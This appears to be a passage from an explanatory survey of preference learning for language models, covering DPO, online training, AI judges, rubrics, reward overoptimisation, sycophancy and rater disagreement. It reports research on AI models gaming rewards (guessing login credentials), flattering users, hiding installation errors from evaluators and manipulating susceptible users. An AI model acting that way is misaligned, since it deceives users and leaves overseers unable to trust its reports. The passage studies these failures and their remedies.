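The saving has a drawback, because the loss covers only the two responses in each pair. Suppose a model gives each response 10% of the time. If training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the other to 1%, the loss falls, since the preferred response is now five times as likely as the other. But the model now gives some other response 94% of the time instead of 80%, and nobody has compared those responses. The penalty for divergence doesn't fully prevent this. Raheja and Pochhi note that in DPO the penalty holds only at the exact optimum and does not restrain the model before it gets there.

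*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a system that must write its audio settings in a strict format. DPO training with a low β made the model worse at keeping to the format. A model trained online, on responses it wrote during training, kept to the format every time, even with β = 0. Online training also included a penalty of −1 for each formatting error, which the DPO loss lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh responses.

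### Fixed comparisons or fresh ones

Developers can keep the DPO loss and still train online by repeatedly having the current model write new pairs of responses and a judge compare them. According to Kim and colleagues, this should help because a fixed dataset may contain few of the responses that the ideal policy would give. Each online round moves the model closer to that policy, so the next batch contains more of them. In their worst case, an offline method needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to make up for a fixed dataset's poor coverage, where ε is the remaining error. In the online version, that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

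They tested the idea on an eight-billion-parameter chat model, with a reward model as the judge. They scored the model by how often an AI evaluator preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length. Before this training, the model scored 32%. Three passes over fixed data raised the score to 41%, while three online rounds raised it to 45%. On a summarisation task, the model trained on fixed data stopped improving after the first pass and then got slightly worse.

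But the judge may be responsible for part of the gain. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gave both methods the same original comparisons. The online version judged new responses with a preference model fitted to those comparisons, so it had no extra information about the simulated judge's preferences. After three rounds it still won 73% of comparisons on average, against 63% for offline DPO, but took nearly three times as long to train.

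Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the separate, explicit preference model, which predicted the judge's preferences better than the one implicit in DPO. They also trained both kinds on randomly flipped labels. The implicit model memorised them completely, while the explicit one stayed at chance, which suggests that DPO is more prone to learning noise. A model trained offline on both the original choices and the explicit model's estimated probabilities won 68%, recovering about half the gap.

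Fresh responses helped only when the preference model judging them was good enough, which depended on the quality of the data. When 30% of the recorded preferences were flipped, the online version still led offline DPO by 54% to 49%. When 45% were flipped, offline DPO reached 38% but the online version fell to 11%, because its preference model had become unreliable and every round trained on that model's choices. The experiment used small models and a simulated judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the percentages may not carry over to human judges or larger systems.

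### AI judges and written principles

People are slow and expensive judges when new responses must be compared in every round. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, gave much of the work to a language model guided by written principles. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against the principles (asking, for example, whether the answer is honest or assists with something harmful) and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become data for supervised fine-tuning. In the second phase, the model writes pairs of responses, and an AI judge picks the one that fits the principles better. Reinforcement learning then proceeds much as in RLHF. In the 2022 version, the AI judged harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

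The principles and the judge's interpretation of them now supply the information about what people want. The interpretation can matter a great deal, because a principle of respecting a person's autonomy does not settle whether the model should warn a climber about a dangerous route. The judge's answer depends on the human writing it learned from and on its earlier training.

Anthropic's current principles, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), leave a lot to interpretation. The document grants that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make a model harder to manipulate, but it also asks the model to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. ARCHES described the same tension between literal obedience and judgment. An AI judge can check whether a response follows a rule about as easily as a person can, but it needs some wisdom itself to assess whether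 a response is wise.

### Rubrics and tests

A rubric is more specific than a constitution. It lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain, often with a weight for each item, and a model scores the response on each item. If people write the rubric, the items and weights reflect what they want, but a model can also write it. *RankBuffer* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model each query with seven answers, ordered from best to worst, and had it write three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The answers came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked them. No person ranked the answers or wrote the criteria, so what people want influenced this reward only through the earlier training of the two language models.

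Marking can also introduce errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that medium-sized models often struggle with complex marking instructions. The researchers had several leading models score each response, took the median score for each criterion, and trained a smaller marking model to match those medians. Taking the median reduces the effect of one model's mistakes but cannot remove a mistake that most of the models share.

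For some tasks, a program can grade the output. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. Researchers call rewards computed this way verifiable rewards. People express what they want by choosing the tasks and deciding what counts as passing. This avoids the noise in human judgments, but it again relies on a written objective, which a system can satisfy without doing what people wanted, as the boat in CoastRunners did. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement is the one the user cared about. Tests guarantee even less, since code can pass all of them and still do the wrong thing on inputs they don't cover.

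Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some environments for training the model to use a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments outside training. Anthropic checked every environment in that part of the training and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

### What developers say they use

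The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes its current approach in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It first trains specialist models for different domains, using rule-based checks or test cases wherever those can verify the result. For other tasks, it no longer uses a conventional reward model, which outputs a single number and needs a large set of human comparisons to train. Instead, the model grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a minimal set of human annotations. But a model that grades its own answers may have the same blind spots in both tasks, and those few annotations are the main human check on them.

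Anthropic still uses human comparisons. The September 2026 system card states that Anthropic hires crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that post-training aims to align the model with the values in the constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Training also uses rewards from tasks, as the computer-use environments show.

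Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown across the field. *Behold Mythos!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built them. Even open-weight models are not released with both their human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders cannot check whose judgments shaped the reward.

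## Where the inference goes wrong: human error, overoptimisation, flattery and disagreement

Publishing the comparisons would let outsiders see whose judgments shaped a reward, but not whether those judgments reflected what the people wanted. Someone who picks tea may want tea, or may want coffee and have picked tea by mistake. Every method so far relies on a choice model to distinguish the two cases.

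### Wants and mistakes

A system might try to learn the choice model from behaviour too, instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, but they make its task easier by assuming it knows that policy perfectly.

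Even then, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, some planner produces the observed behaviour, even if it does so by ignoring R. In a less artificial example, a perfect planner with reward R behaves identically to a perfectly perverse planner, which always picks the worst option, with reward −R. Someone who loses at chess in twelve moves may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching the person in other environments could settle what the queue at the café was worth, but it can't distinguish these two planners, because they behave identically in every environment.

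When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Turning (p, R) into its perverse twin takes only two sign changes, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd pairs are also among the shortest. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner chooses the highest immediate reward, so the person never makes a mistake. A realistic account needs more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why it shifts the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic pair is therefore longer, but they don't prove it, and their result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language.

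People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system needs some too. One candidate is the assumption that people's choices are noisily rational, although it is certainly wrong in detail.

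Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong a choice model can be without misleading a system that has unlimited data. A system that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error. One that assumes noisily rational choice tolerates a wrong λ, provided the true λ is positive, because the mistake only rescales the learned reward. With few observations, a wrong λ can still mislead the system, as in the tea example. If the system only needs to identify the best policies, not rank them all, it also tolerates other patterns of error, as long as the person is still most likely to choose the best action in each situation.

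Errors in the discount factor γ are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error, the learned reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one. The shaping terms that behaviour can't determine cancel out only at the right γ. If Φ is 1,000 in two successive situations, moving γ from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the shaping term from 100 to 90, and that difference of 10 is as large as the value of the coffee in the café example. The same result holds for errors about where each action leads. These are worst cases and don't establish how far the learned reward usually is from the true one. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence.

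### Overoptimisation

Reward models fitted to comparisons are most reliable on responses like those people compared. Training against such a model favours whichever responses score highest, including any that the model overrates. Overoptimisation occurs when training raises the score while making the responses worse by people's actual preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for large numbers of human judgments. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest learned score. If d is the square root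 of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last d becomes log d.

Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for the learned score then delivers only half the apparent improvement, but the true score still rises. For it to fall, the errors must behave differently among the highest-scoring responses. Some errors are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant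 to every score doesn't change the rankings.

Methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO, are also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true score.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true improvement that is roughly proportional to

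√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the reference model. If K is much smaller than log M, the system leaves improvement on the table. If K is much larger, it risks overoptimising. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best true score achieved grew in line with √(log M). That quantity rises by only about 40% over the whole range, although the data grow 500-fold. The pattern survived when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing responses, so the result still needs testing with human judges and full training.

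Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the reference judge gave a higher peak rating to the writer trained by the verdict-only judge. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on a chess-style Elo scale, then fell to 501 as training continued.

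The reference judge may have favoured the verdict-only judges, since it was also a verdict-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, too few to show a difference. Highly rated writers could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best-rated writer began with the same line.

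The usual defence is a penalty for straying from the reference model, which limits the damage but does not correct the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, with no better true score at a given divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty narrows the search, but the system still optimises the same faulty reward within it. A strong penalty can also prevent real improvement. Raychev and colleagues tested penalty strengths (β) from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest gave the highest reference rating.

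A more direct response is pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Developers can estimate that uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores, although this won't reveal a mistake they all share. Developers can also repair the reward after training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward from the differences between a model's responses before and after RLHF. They split the reconstructed reward into features, found those unusually active in known examples of exploitation, and retrained the model without rewarding them. The method identified exploitative features with over 90% precision and kept the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. Because it needs examples of the exploit, it is better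 suited to repairing a known fault than to finding a new one.

### Sycophancy

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it lavishly praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone for stopping their psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. On 2 May, it blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had released the update despite testers' concerns.

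Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes this behaviour more common. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the responses the starting model would write. In other words, agreeing responses must have a higher average than correcting ones after the exponential has given extra weight to high scores. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity called β here, so in their paper a larger β means harder optimisation.)

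With gentle optimisation, this reduces to comparing the average rewards. Harder optimisation can reverse the result. Suppose a model agrees half the time, and every correcting response scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and 10% score 4, an average of 0.4. Gentle optimisation (β = 10) lowers the rate of agreement slightly, to 49%. Harder optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 70%, because the agreeing responses that score 4 come to make up most of the model's output. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

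Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n on a separate set of responses. Increasing n raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and lowered it on the rest, as the theory predicted.

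The bias towards agreement comes from raters' comparisons of responses. Raters may prefer a supportive response because it is more pleasant or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

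Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, and the resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF of all those that don't increase it. In the example with β = 1, subtracting 0.85 from the reward of every agreeing response would hold agreement at 50%. Any sycophancy the starting model already had would remain.

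Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty without testing it, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. In practice, the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement and some way of knowing that the user is wrong. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs in how they frame a question, and a neutral response can be hard to tell from mild endorsement. Training against an unreliable detector would also reward responses that agree in ways it misses, which is another case of overoptimisation.

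### Evaluators who see too little

A rater who never rewards flattery can still reward a failure that looks like a success. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what a system does. The evaluator estimates each outcome from the visible part and compares the estimates. Training then favours behaviour that makes the evaluator expect a good outcome.

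In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message so that the log looks clean. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the result more than they would under the best policy. The opposite fault, overjustification, is serving the user less well in order to avoid being underrated, for instance by filling the log with detail the user doesn't want. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, and RLHF arrives at a policy that isn't the best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults.

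Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge computer programs or answers to questions about long passages. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Participants accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models now gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. People with more time to check would presumably catch more errors, but commercial raters also work quickly.

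In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An audit that sampled typical conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety training or a second model to veto bad responses helped in some cases, but in others led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often such targeting happens with real users.

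Giving evaluators more time and a fuller view of what the system did would make these mistakes rarer. Lang and colleagues also suggest that the choice model should include what the evaluator could see and would infer from it. The sensible intern did this by allowing that the doctor might not know about the allergy. Such a model can recover more of what the evaluator wants, but some reward functions may remain impossible to distinguish, and developers rarely know exactly what an evaluator believed.

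Raters' working conditions might also distort their judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress may come to reward different responses. Individual moods would largely average out over many labels, but a bias would remain if working conditions pushed many raters in the same direction. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and has no data yet.

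### Pooled disagreement

Even careful, well-informed raters may want different things. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A by 1 unit of reward and 40 prefer answer B by 10. If everyone reliably picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Yet B is worth 3.4 units more on average, assuming units are comparable between people. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, training on that reward with β = 0.1 makes the model give A 98% of the time.

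Noise would reveal some of the difference in strength. With λ = 1, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time and the second would almost always pick B, so B would win by 56 to 44. But noise reveals little about differences between strong preferences, because someone who prefers B by 10 and someone who prefers it by 100 both pick it nearly every time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or what they are trying to achieve. They proved that fitting a single score to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

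Borda count can overrule a majority. If 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and the data cover every pair equally, Borda count puts B first even though 60 of the 100 people prefer A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A would have won, so the winner can depend on which other answers the developer happened to include. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 people who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

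Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign of hidden context, and the system can then choose a response for which even the low end of the range is acceptable. The researchers tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two, and using its scores cautiously made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training.

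A range of scores doesn't show why people disagree. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, recommends designing data collection to find the reasons, instead of relying on whatever comparisons are available. For example, developers could show the same pair of responses to people with different goals. That would help separate the groups, but comparisons alone would still barely distinguish 40 people who strongly prefer B from 40 who are desperate for it.
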